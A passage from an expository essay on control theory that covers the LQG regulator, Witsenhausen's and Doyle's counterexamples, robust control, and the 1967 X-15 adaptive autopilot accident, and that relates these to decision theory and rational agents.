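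According to Lee, the guarantee requires a linear plant, a quadratic cost, no limit on the size of actions, and measurements whose quality does not depend on the actions. The designer must also know the model. If an action could improve later measurements, it might be worth taking for that reason alone, and estimation and control would no longer be separate problems. Under the LQG assumptions, the regulator is optimal even though it never acts in order to learn.

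### Witsenhausen's two drivers

The guarantee that a linear controller is optimal also requires a single controller to make all the decisions and remember all the measurements. Some control theorists had conjectured that linear plants, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise were enough to make a linear controller optimal, but *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) showed that they are not.

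In terms of the car, his problem has two drivers who act once each and cannot talk. The first sees the offset $x_0$ exactly and moves the car by $u_1$ to a new offset $x_1$. The second sees $x_1$ through mist, with an error whose variance is 1, and then tries to remove it with a correction $u_2$. The total cost is

$$k^2u_1^2 + (x_1 - u_2)^2,$$

so the second driver steers for free but pays for any offset that remains.

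Let $k = 0.1$, and let the initial offset have a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the first driver does nothing, the second misjudges the position by about 1 cm, and the expected cost is about 0.99. If the first driver steers the car all the way to the centre, the expected cost is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The best pair of linear rules has an expected cost of 0.99.

Witsenhausen's nonlinear rule has a cost of 0.404. The first driver moves the car to exactly 10 cm right if it is anywhere on the right, and to exactly 10 cm left if it is anywhere on the left. The second driver only has to tell +10 from −10, which is almost always possible from a reading with a typical error of 1 cm. The first driver's steering therefore both moves the car and signals its position to the second driver. The usual proof fails because it assumes that actions can't change how uncertain a later decision-maker will be.

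Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists but didn't identify it. He also found that rules with more than two target positions did even better. He expected the problem to matter for air traffic, high-speed ground transport and space missions, where widely separated stations act on different data. It also affects a single controller with too little memory, because its earlier and later decisions are then like those of two people who don't share all their data.

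The missing memory alone does not make linear rules suboptimal. The cost in Witsenhausen's problem also contains a product of the two drivers' decisions, because the second driver has to match what the first has done. In *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, Bansal and Basar proved that linear rules remain optimal in a family of similar problems whenever the cost has no such product.

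### The regulator as a rational agent

Within its assumptions, the LQG regulator meets Russell and Norvig's definition of a rational agent. The Kalman filter turns the percept sequence into beliefs. The utility is the negative of the total cost, and the control law is a policy that gives an action for each belief. Lee's version of the separation theorem states that no other controller with the same measurements has a lower expected cost.

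Unlike the earlier devices, the regulator has a filter with an explicit model of the plant, which it uses to predict the effect of each correction. The filter's belief about the plant's state can be wrong and changes as measurements come in. An engineer can print out this belief as a mean and variance, whereas an observer could credit the thermostat with a belief only by choosing to describe it that way.

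The utility is harder to find in the machine, because the designer's computer solves the Riccati equation in advance and the controller needs only the resulting gain. While it runs, the controller multiplies an estimate of the state by −0.618, without comparing actions or calculating costs. The comparison of alternatives that defines expected-utility maximisation happened earlier, when the controller was designed.

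### Beliefs as states

Most problems with hidden states are not linear or Gaussian. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, treated the general case, which AI researchers now call a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent can't see the state $s$, but after each action $a$ it receives an observation $o$ whose probability depends on the new state. If $b(s)$ is its present belief, Bayes' rule gives the next one:

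$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the future, so it can replace the state. The agent then has an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs, and Bellman's equation applies as before.

In a choice like the bridge decision, taking the bridge has an expected utility of $100 - 80b$, where $b$ is the probability that it is closed, while the valley road always gives 85. The value of the better option therefore falls in a straight line until $b = 0.1875$ and stays at 85 after that. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, which uses machine maintenance as its example, proves that with finitely many steps left the best achievable payoff is always piecewise linear and convex in the belief probabilities, as it is here.

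The traffic bulletin was worth hearing because the graph of value against belief bends upwards. The bulletin would move the belief from 0.3 to either 0 or 1, and on such a graph the weighted average of the values at those two points is never lower than the value at 0.3. Unlike an LQG regulator, an agent that solves this kind of problem will give up some reward for information if the amount is small enough.

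A value function over beliefs is hard to compute because there are so many possible beliefs. With two states, a belief is a single number, but with three continuous variables it is a function over three-dimensional space, and the value function must assign a value to every such function. Åström wrote in 1975 that nobody had yet solved a realistic problem this way, and that the enthusiasm of the 1960s for nonlinear stochastic control had ended in despair. The LQG problem can be solved because a Gaussian belief needs only a mean and a variance, and the designer can calculate beforehand how the variance will change over time.

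Researchers have since found other special cases with convenient structure. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, studied problems in which the cost of control depends on how far it changes the plant's natural behaviour, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. Under optimal control, each trajectory's probability is its natural probability multiplied by $e^{-\text{cost}}$, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. If a block would drift left or right with equal probability, and ending on the right costs 1.1 more, the optimal controller sends it left three times out of four.

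Finding the best control in these problems means calculating probabilities, so methods for approximating beliefs can also approximate actions. Kappen and colleagues used one such method to plan the stacking of 40 blocks in eight positions, a version of a classic AI planning task. An exact method needed about 15 gigabytes of memory for only four blocks in six positions. But the states in these problems were fully visible, so the result doesn't remove the difficulty of planning over beliefs.

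### What the designer supplies

The regulator's beliefs depend on probabilities that its designer specified. The filter calculates its error variance from the assumed noise and never checks it against the readings. If the designer assumed a noise variance of 1 in the readings but the true value is 100, the filter still uses a gain of 0.618 and reports an error variance of 0.618, while the actual error variance is about 45. A human driver whose predictions were repeatedly off by 10 cm would begin to doubt the instruments. Strict Bayesian updating does not help, because the design assigns the model a probability of 1, which no evidence can lower.

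Åström thought the main difficulty in applications was often getting a model of the plant and its disturbances. The usual solution is to experiment on the plant and fit a model to the results, which takes time and skilled staff. In the applications he reviewed, including paper machines and supertanker autopilots, the fitted models predicted the finished controller's performance very accurately.

The designer also chooses the costs, sometimes because they describe what someone wants and sometimes for other reasons. For a ship's autopilot, the average drag from using the rudder and sailing at an angle is approximately quadratic, so the cost measures something physical. Åström also gives a commercial argument for minimising variance. Suppose a paper mill's customers accept a batch if no more than one sheet in 40 weighs less than 80 grams. If the weights have a standard deviation of 2 grams,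 the mill must aim for an average of about 84 grams. If better control halves the standard deviation, the mill can aim for about 82 grams and use less pulp.

In other cases the weights are closer to tuning knobs. *Control System Design*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, gives the rule of thumb of weighting each variable by one over the square of its largest acceptable size. A driver who would accept offsets of 20 cm and corrections of 5 cm would use weights of 1/400 and 1/25, which give a gain of about 0.22. If the car then responded too slowly, the designer would raise the weight on the offset and try again. Each new regulator is optimal, but for a cost that the designer changed because the previous optimum was unsatisfactory. Optimality also does not protect the regulator from errors in the model, since adding the filter removes the safety margins that are guaranteed when the regulator sees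 the full state.

The regulator's objective is more restrictive than decision theory requires. It minimises the expected sum of the costs at each step, so it ranks a journey that certainly costs 100 equally with one that costs 0 or 200 on the toss of a coin. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow an agent to prefer the safe journey, or to care only about the largest offset of the whole trip. Designers can sometimes keep the additive form by enlarging the state. Lee does this for a cost on *changes* in steering, by including the previous steering action in the state. The state could also include the largest offset so far, but the problem would no longer be linear and quadratic.

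The designer also fixes the options. The driver's regulator can choose only a steering correction, so it can't slow down, turn on the fog lights or wait in a lay-by. This doesn't make it irrational by Russell and Norvig's definition, which doesn't require an agent to invent new options. But much of people's skill at making decisions lies in noticing an option that nobody listed.

### Which controllers are optimal for something?

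In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Kalman reversed the problem by asking whether a control law already in use would be optimal for some cost function. Bellman and Kalaba had asked a similar question in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963) and solved it in some simple cases.

For the driver, let the cost be $q x^2 + r u^2$. Repeating the earlier derivation gives

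$$K = \frac{P}{r+P}, \qquad P = q + \frac{rP}{r+P} = q + rK.$$

The first equation can be rearranged as $P = rK/(1-K)$. Putting this into the second gives

$$\frac{q}{r} = \frac{K^2}{1-K}.$$

Any gain between 0 and 1 is therefore optimal for some ratio of the offset weight to the correction weight. A gain of 0.618 corresponds to a ratio of 1, a gain of 0.5 to a ratio of 0.5, and a gain of 0.9 to a ratio of 8.1. The driver who steers back by half the offset acts as though squared offsets mattered half as much as squared corrections, even if they chose one half because it was easy to calculate. Only the ratio can be inferred from the gain, because multiplying both weights by ten changes no decision. Similarly, doubling every utility in decision theory leaves all preferences unchanged.

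Gains between 1 and 2 also stabilise the car, but no sensible cost function makes them optimal, because the formula would require a negative weight, which would reward either offsets or steering. With a gain of 1.5, a car that is 10 cm to the right ends up 5 cm to the left, apart from gusts. With a gain of 0.5, it ends up 5 cm to the right, which carries the same penalty, and the driver has steered only a third as far. A gain of exactly 1 is optimal only if steering is not penalised.

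So a controller may hold its set point reliably without being optimal for any cost of this kind. In this example, that happens because the driver looks only once a second. If the driver could watch and steer continuously, every positive gain would be optimal for some ratio. For more complicated continuous plants with one input, Kalman showed that a stabilising law is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if the feedback doesn't amplify disturbances at any frequency.

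The answer to Kalman's question also depends on which costs are allowed. The cost $(u + 1.5x)^2$ is zero when the driver follows the rule with a gain of 1.5 and positive otherwise, so the rule is optimal for that cost. A cost like this can be written for every control law, as it was for the triangle running in circles. Kalman's question has an informative answer because he ruled out costs that merely restate the rule.

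## Doyle's counterexample: an optimal controller with no margin for error

The LQG regulator has the lowest expected cost of any controller if the plant behaves exactly as the designer's model predicts. Real plants always deviate at least slightly from the model. For example, an aircraft's control surfaces act more strongly at high speed, and motors weaken with age. Engineers therefore also need to know how wrong the model can be before the controlled plant becomes unstable.

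In the 1970s, the first attempts to apply LQG theory to realistic problems disappointed the theory's supporters. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, describe a classified study in which an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. They blame the failure on inadequate attention to stability margins, which earlier engineers had treated as essential.

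### Gain margin and phase margin

The gain margin is the range of factors by which a loop's gain can be multiplied without making the loop unstable. The driver who steered back by half the offset once a second had a stable loop for any gain below 2, so the steering could respond up to four times as sharply as expected.

The phase margin is the extra lag that a feedback loop can have before it becomes unstable. Engineers express this lag as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle of oscillation. Suppose a driver watches the road continuously and moves the car back at 1 cm a second for each centimetre of offset. If the driver reacts too late, the car overshoots, and with a delay of 1.57 seconds the swings stop dying out. Each full swing then takes 6.28 seconds, four times the delay, so the phase margin is a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees.

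Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, quote a military specification that requires the flight controls of piloted aircraft to have both margins. The reasons given include errors in the mathematical model, ageing parts, and incorrect adjustment during maintenance.

### What a view of the whole state guarantees

If a linear-quadratic regulator measures the whole state and acts continuously, the loop stays stable even when the gain falls by up to half or rises without limit. The loop also tolerates a phase lag of up to 60 degrees, but the guarantee doesn't cover both errors at once.

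The factor of one half comes from unstable plants. Suppose a deviation $x$ grows at a rate equal to its own size unless the controller acts, so that $dx/dt = x + u$, and let the cost be $qx^2 + u^2$. The optimal gain is $1 + \sqrt{1+q}$, and deviations die out as long as the actual gain exceeds 1. With $q = 3$, the optimal gain is 3, so it can fall to a third of its value. With $q$ close to zero, the controller acts as little as it can and the optimal gain is barely above 2, so it can fall only by half.

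For more complicated plants, the guarantee follows from Kalman's result that the feedback in an optimal regulator doesn't amplify disturbances at any frequency. Let the complex number $g$ describe how much a signal of some frequency grows and lags in one trip round the loop. The loop sustains an oscillation if $g = -1$. Kalman's condition is

$$|1 + g| \ge 1,$$

so $g$ always stays at least 1 away from $-1$. If the gain changes by a factor $m$, the loop sustains an oscillation only if $g = -1/m$. For every $m$ above one half, that point lies less than 1 away from $-1$, where $g$ never goes. A pure lag rotates $g$ around zero without changing its size, so it can bring $g$ to $-1$ only if $g$ has size 1. A point of size 1 that is at least 1 away from $-1$ is also at least 60 degrees away from it.

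Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983), in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, extended the guarantee to nonlinear plants in which the action enters linearly. The controller must still measure every state variable exactly, and the penalty on actions must be quadratic. If the penalty grows with the fourth power of the action, the gain can safely fall only to three quarters of its designed value. Acting at intervals also weakens the guarantee. The optimal driver from the previous section, who looks once a second and uses a gain of 0.618, loses stability if the steering responds more than 3.24 times as sharply as expected.

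Engineers still rely on the result. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares a linear-quadratic regulator with another design for suppressing an aircraft's rolling oscillations. The two have similar margins in the case examined, but the paper considers it an advantage that theory guarantees the regulator's margins at every flight condition.

### Doyle's two-state plant

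The engineer John Doyle, then at Honeywell, asked whether any such guarantee survives when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state. The whole abstract of Doyle (1978), *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, is "There are none," meaning that no such guarantee survives.

His plant has two states, of which the controller measures only the first:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

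Without control, both states grow exponentially. The same random disturbance $w$, of intensity $\sigma$, pushes both of them, and the measurement noise $v$ has intensity 1. The cost is $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. The optimal controller is

$$u = -f(\hat{x}_1 + \hat{x}_2), \qquad f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q},$$

and the filter corrects each estimate at a rate of $d$ times the difference between the measurement and its prediction, where

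$$d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

Let $q$ and $\sigma$ both be 60. Then $f = d = 2 + \sqrt{64} = 10$.

Now suppose that the plant multiplies every action by $m$, while the filter's model still assumes a factor of 1. A regulator that could see both states would be stable for any $m$ above 0.2. For the controller with the filter, Maxwell's method gives a fourth-degree polynomial. Two of its coefficients depend on $m$, and stability requires both to be positive:

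$$d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)df = 16 + 200(m-1) > 0,$$

$$1 + (1-m)df = 1 + 100(1-m) > 0.$$

The first condition requires $m > 0.92$ and the second $m < 1.01$. An increase in gain of just over 1% therefore destabilises the optimal controller. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The full Routh–Hurwitz test raises the lower limit to about 0.93 and leaves the upper limit at 1.01. At $m = 1.02$ the deviation grows slowly but without bound, doubling about every 16 seconds if time is in seconds.

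The margins shrink toward zero as $q$ and $\sigma$ grow. Even when both are close to zero, $f$ and $d$ are about 4 and the gain can rise by only about 6.25%. Doyle pointed out that engineers often reduced the relative penalty on actions, or assumed more noise in the plant, hoping to make a design less sensitive to errors. In this example, either change makes the design more sensitive. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a discrete-time version of the example that tolerates a rise in gain of only 0.07%.

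But adding a filter doesn't always reduce the margins. If the driver who looks once a second has to use noisy readings and a Kalman filter, the steering can respond up to 6 times as sharply as expected, compared with 3.24 times for the driver who sees the offset exactly. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that any given LQG controller remains stable if the errors in its model are small enough, and that the extra cost grows only with the square of the error. Doyle showed that no single tolerance, however small, holds for all LQG problems.

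### A filter with the wrong model

Lehtomaki and colleagues explain that the margins of the full-state regulator would still apply if an engineer changed the filter's model whenever the plant changed and left both gains alone. In practice the filter keeps its old model, and they confirm that the margins are then not guaranteed.

If every action is 2% stronger than in the filter's model, the measurements will differ from the filter's predictions. The model includes only two sources for such a difference, disturbances in the plant and noise in the sensor. The filter therefore changes its estimate of the state, even though the error is in the gain. The controller then acts on the wrong estimate, and its next action is again 2% too strong.

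A controller with small stability margins may look reasonable in simulation when the simulated plant matches the model. Lehtomaki and colleagues show a published design with a phase margin of less than 10 degrees. Doyle advised LQG designers to test the margins of each design, as engineers using older methods already did.

### Restoring the margins

One remedy is loop transfer recovery, in which the designer designs the filter for a large, fictitious disturbance that enters the plant at the same point as the controller's actions. An error in the strength of an action then resembles a disturbance the filter already accounts for.

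In Doyle's plant this means removing $w$ from the first equation. With $f$ still 10 and an assumed intensity of 60, the gain can rise by 13%. With an intensity of a million it can triple, and with a trillion it can rise about 70-fold. Across these three intensities, the filter's gain on the first state rises from 6 to 47 to about 1,400, so the controller responds much more to sensor noise. The filter is no longer optimal for the actual disturbances, and according to lecture slides from UC Berkeley (2016), the procedure is not an optimal control method. Full recovery also requires a minimum-phase plant, which rules out plants that first respond in the wrong direction.

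H-infinity control gives up the assumption that disturbances are random and treats them as the moves of an opponent. Let the driver who sees the offset exactly play against an opponent who chooses each gust $w_t$ and pays a price $\lambda$ for its square. The driver tries to minimise, and the opponent to maximise,

$$\sum_t \big(x_t^2 + u_t^2 - \lambda w_t^2\big).$$

When the penalty on gusts is very high, the opponent barely uses them, and the driver's best gain is the familiar 0.618. At a penalty of 3 the best gain is 0.82, and it approaches 1 as the penalty falls towards 2. Below 2, the opponent can make the total as large as it likes. If the driver starts in the centre and uses a gain of 1, the squared offsets and corrections never add up to more than twice the sum of the squared gusts, whatever pattern the gusts follow.

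With this guarantee, the cautious driver's average cost in random gusts is 24% above the minimum. In a steady wind of 10 cm a second, which is extremely improbable under the random model, the cautious driver's cost is 200 a second and the other driver's is 362. But the cautious driver tolerates sharp steering less well, losing stability when the car responds 2 times as strongly as expected, compared with 3.24 times for the other driver. Being robust to one kind of surprise doesn't make a controller robust to another, so the designer has to state which errors matter.

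Doyle (1996) admits in *Robust and optimal control* that assuming noise always occurs at the worst frequency would seem misguided as a model of noise alone. But the same mathematics also covers errors in the plant. A designer can represent such an error as a disturbance whose size depends on the controller's own signals, then require stability for every error up to a given size. Doyle describes this as a compromise on performance.

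Engineers still make this compromise in the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, each of which has more than 300 controllers. These controllers hold the instrument at its operating point but also add sensor noise to the measurements. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) use LQG theory to calculate the least noise that any controller could add. The controllers that achieve this minimum are too close to instability, so MacMillan and McCuller add an H-infinity requirement and find the best controller with an acceptable margin. Engineers can still use the LQG solution to see how much performance they give up for that margin.

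No method can guarantee good margins for every plant. Doyle (2014), in *40 years of robust control*, gives the example of a person balancing a stick on a hand with a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds. For a stick one metre long, every controller has some frequency at which the error is at least 2.6 times the noise in what the person sees. For a 25 cm stick the factor is about 6.5. These limits come from the plant, whereas the fragility of the 1978 example can be removed by using a less optimal filter. Doyle calls such fragility "gratuitous".

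### Agents who distrust their models

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought robust control into decision theory. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004), a decision-maker has an approximate model but fears that the data come from another model close to it, and so plays a game against an imaginary opponent who chooses that other model.

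Relative entropy, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, limits the opponent. If random gusts have a variance of 1, shifting their average by $w$ produces a relative entropy of $w^2/2$. The opponent's penalty for each gust in the driver's game can therefore also be read as a penalty for departing from the driver's model.

Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002), in *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, connect this to the max-min expected utility of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. A max-min agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one. It calculates each action's expected utility under the distribution that is worst for that action, and chooses the action with the highest result.

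The driver choosing between the bridge and the valley road took the bridge when the probability of closure was 0.1. A driver who thinks 0.1 is only an approximation, and wants to allow for anything up to 0.2, values the bridge at 84 and so takes the valley road, which is worth 85. In this one decision, the driver behaves like an expected-utility maximiser who believes the probability of closure is 0.2.

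An agent that guarded against every possible model would never cross a bridge. Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, limit the alternatives an agent considers by asking how often a statistical test would confuse each one with the agent's own model. If the driver has records of 10 earlier days, the best test for distinguishing a closure rate of 0.1 from one of 0.2 is wrong about 32% of the time. With 100 days, it is wrong about 8% of the time. If the records suggest a rate of 0.1, allowing for 0.2 is therefore sensible after 10 days but much harder to defend after 100.

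### A better prior or a safety margin

A Bayesian can reply that none of this counts against maximising expected utility. Doyle's designer assigned probability 1 to an input gain of exactly 1, which nobody believes of a real motor. Suppose the designer instead thinks the gain is 1 with probability 0.99 and 1.02 with probability 0.01. At a gain of 1.02 the cost per second grows without limit, so the controller's long-run expected cost is infinite, and any controller that is stable at both gains is better. The designer could also treat the unknown gain as part of the state, and the best policy might then include small test actions to learn the gain.

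This reply seems to identify the fault correctly, but it is hard to act on. The unknown gain multiplies the action, so the enlarged problem is no longer linear. The separation principle then fails, and the designer has to plan over beliefs, which is rarely practical.

The infinite cost that protects the Bayesian also depends on the objective. At $m = 1.02$, the squared deviation grows by about 9% a second. If the objective discounts future costs faster than that, the total is finite, and the Bayesian may accept a slow loss of control in exchange for better performance now. A bell-shaped prior for the gain causes the opposite problem, because it gives a tiny probability to a gain below zero, at which the actions push the plant the wrong way. No fixed linear controller can stabilise Doyle's plant at both positive and negative gains, so all of them have an infinite expected cost and the criterion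 gives no basis for choosing between them.

Control engineers avoid these difficulties by requiring stability first and optimising afterwards. Vernade and colleagues describe predictable and safe behaviour over time as a central objective of control. Stability comes first because a linear model usually describes a plant only near its normal operating conditions. An unstable plant soon leaves those conditions, and the calculated cost then no longer describes what is happening.

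A richer prior also covers only the errors that someone has thought to include. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* separates uncertainty about which of several models is right from the fear that all of them are wrong. Updating with Bayes' rule addresses the first but helps little with the second, and *Recursive Robust Estimation and Control Without Commitment* (2005) describes using the rule as an expression of faith in one's model. A margin of 60 degrees, by contrast, protects against a lag from any source, including a slow valve that nobody modelled.

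But margins can also mislead. Lehtomaki and colleagues give an example with two inputs that appears to have an unlimited upward gain margin and a phase margin of 106 degrees, although a slight coupling between the inputs would make it unstable. An engineer who decides which errors to guard against is judging which are plausible, much as a Bayesian does, but without assigning probabilities. So the engineer's method is better seen as a practical substitute for a prior that nobody can write down or compute with than as a refutation of expected utility.

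More data can reduce the need for caution, but fragile plants require a lot of data. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) studied a discrete-time plant modelled on Doyle's, in which one number sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on actions. When that number falls by a factor of 100, a controller learned from experiments needs about 1,000 times as much data to come equally close to the optimum. Fitting a model and acting as if it were true is the best approach when there is enough data, but Lee and colleagues note that when there is too little, a fixed robust controller that ignores the data can be hard to outperform.

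## The X-15 autopilot: adjusting a controller in flight

A fixed controller can control a plant that stays within its stability margins, but a rocket plane can leave them within a minute. The X-15, which NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, dropped from the wing of a B-52 bomber at about 45,000 feet, climbed under rocket power and glided back to land about 12 minutes later. Pilots steered it with movable tail surfaces, whose effect depends on the pressure of the oncoming air. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the plane flew as high as 354,200 feet, where this pressure was almost zero, and at pressures of up to 1,889 pounds per square foot, close to atmospheric pressure at sea level.

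Suppose that once a second a controller corrects a deviation $x$ by $k$ times its size, and that the air multiplies the effect of the correction by $b$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,b\,x_t.$$

In thick air, where $b = 1$, a gain of 0.5 halves the deviation every second. In thin air, where $b$ might be 0.01, the same gain removes only 0.5% of the deviation every second. A gain of 50 would halve the deviation in thin air, but in thick air it would multiply the deviation by −49 every second.

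Engineers can deal with this by measuring airspeed and altitude in flight and looking up the gain in a table. Building the table requires accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics, which was hard to get at six times the speed of sound. Honeywell's MH-96, which flew on only one of the three X-15s, did not use such a table.

### Finding the highest safe gain

The MH-96 contained a simple description of how the aircraft should respond to the stick. When the pilot commanded a new pitch rate (how fast the nose moves up or down), the desired rate moved smoothly toward it, covering about 63% of the change in half a second. Gyroscopes measured the actual rate. The controller multiplied the difference between the desired and actual rates by a gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. With a high enough gain, the aircraft would follow the desired response closely at any altitude.

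The MH-96 adjusted this gain by detecting the first sign of instability. When the gain is too high, the loop that drives the tail surfaces begins to oscillate at a known frequency. An electronic filter picked out movement near this frequency, and a circuit compared its size with a preset level. The autopilot raised the gain when the oscillation was below this level and lowered it when the oscillation was above. If the tail became twice as effective, the oscillation grew and the autopilot lowered the gain by about half, so the product $kb$ stayed roughly constant.

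The loop was therefore designed to have almost no gain margin. Like Ashby's homeostat, the MH-96 adjusted itself while operating, but the homeostat tried settings at random, whereas the MH-96 moved its gain in a direction its designers had worked out beforehand.

The autopilot flew 65 times, starting in December 1961, and only two lasting failures affected its performance. NASA found that it gave nearly the same response in almost all aerodynamic conditions and compensated for changes to the aircraft's shape. In a simulator, it gave acceptable handling even when engineers changed the aerodynamics so much that nobody could fly the aircraft without it. Its biggest advantage came during re-entry, when its high gain damped out oscillations before the air pressure rose sharply.

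But the gain was above or below its critical value most of the time. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements could all contain the frequency the filter was meant to detect, and they drove the gain down. Play in the mechanical linkages could hide the oscillation and let the gain drift too high. Pilots usually didn't notice either error in flight.

Pilots also noticed less benefit than the designers had expected. The other two X-15s had dampers with fixed gains that the pilot could select, and pilots rated them about the same as the adaptive system except where the air was thin. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, former X-15 pilot Milton Thompson and James Welsh concluded that fixed-gain dampers had been satisfactory even beyond Mach 6 and that the need for an adaptive system was "still questionable".

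### 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams began the MH-96's last flight at 10:30 a.m. A minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in a wing-tip pod began to arc. The motor had flown before, but only at lower altitudes. According to the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, warning lights for the flight computer and instruments came on about 20 seconds after the electrical disturbance started, and the disturbance lasted almost three minutes.

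The electrical noise repeatedly drove the MH-96's gains down. This would have done little harm in thick air, but the autopilot also used its gains to switch on and off the small rockets that steered the aircraft in near vacuum. The gains normally rose to their maximum in thin air, so the rockets came on when the average gain reached 90% and went off when it fell to 60%. The noise kept the rockets off for most of the time the aircraft was above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit showed this.

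The nose had begun to drift to the right during a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre. Near the top of the climb, Adams changed to a second stick that controlled the rockets directly. His main attitude instrument had two modes, and he seems to have mistaken one for the other. His corrections turned the nose further away from the direction of flight until the aircraft was flying sideways. It went into a spin at about 230,000 feet and five times the speed of sound.

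The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down in a steep dive at about 120,000 feet. The gains had risen to their maximum during the spin because large stick movements and fast rotation had hidden the oscillation that normally lowered them. As the air thickened, the tail became more effective and the pitch gain should have fallen quickly. Instead, the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees a second, completing a cycle about every 1.5 seconds. Since the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and he died.

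### What caused the loss

In 1970, Thompson and Welsh attributed the loss only partly to the adaptive system, because faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented this particular problem. But they wrote that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", since it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. It had functioned as designed, but the design had not allowed for this combination of circumstances. Pilots had briefly lost control of roll in a similar way on two earlier flights.

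Almost four decades later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and fell in a spin. With a redesigned adaptive controller, it completed the flight almost as well with the fault as without it.

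They concluded that a sudden change in the actuators could have led to the crash, that the MH-96's gains were inadequate once this happened, and that the MH-96 had lacked a mathematical proof of stability. They wrote that later theory had corrected this deficiency, and claimed that with modern controllers all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe.

That last claim goes far beyond what the simulation showed. The simulation assumed the 80% loss, whereas the NASA accounts describe noise that lowered the gains, kept the rockets off and affected the instruments. It also modelled the pilot as a simple feedback loop, which could not misread a display. The simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, but the real one did, and its fatal oscillation began afterwards. The new controller also measured more variables than the MH-96, added integral action and used gains prepared for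 ten flight conditions, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from a better method of adaptation. In the later *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe their work more cautiously as an examination of "how and what if" scenarios.

NASA later re-examined the accident to reduce the risk to new aerospace vehicles. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The review covered the people and the other equipment as well as the autopilot. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) traces the loss of control to failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, which affected both the aircraft's motion and the pilot's decisions.

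According to Barshi and colleagues, the accident started with the arcing motor, which managers had not required anyone to test for high altitude. They found that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to possible control problems and false readings. Ground control had clear signs of trouble but kept telling him that he looked "real good", and the flight would very likely have been recoverable if they had aborted it. Barshi and colleagues list the MH-96 as a contributing factor, because engineers already knew that it tended to oscillate near maximum gain. But they also conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he changed sticks, as he was supposed to do.

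So the adaptive system caused the aircraft to break up, though it did not start the accident. This account seems stronger than the 2008 simulation's because it explains why the rockets were off and why the oscillation came only after the spin, and it doesn't depend on damage to a tail surface.

Jeb Orr, who analysed the autopilot for the review, used describing functions, a method from before simulations were easy to run. A describing function replaces a nonlinear part, such as an actuator with a limited speed, with the gain and lag it would have for an oscillation of a given size. Such an actuator lags more as the oscillation grows, and an engineer can calculate the size at which the control loop would sustain the oscillation. In NASA's article *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, Orr warns that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed this case.

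The same article describes a later NASA design, an adaptive component for the Space Launch System rocket, which engineers tested on an F/A-18 aircraft in 2013. The component raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear, but it only adjusts a fixed-gain controller that engineers have already designed.

### Proving that adaptation is stable

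Dydek and colleagues' controller is a model-reference adaptive controller. The reference model describes the response the designer wants, as the desired pitching rate did in the MH-96. The MH-96 changed its gain according to the size of an oscillation, whereas controllers of this kind change their parameters according to the error $e$ between the plant's output and the reference model's.

An early version from 1958, the MIT rule, moves a parameter $\theta$ in whichever direction reduces the squared error:

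$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -k\,e\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta}.$$

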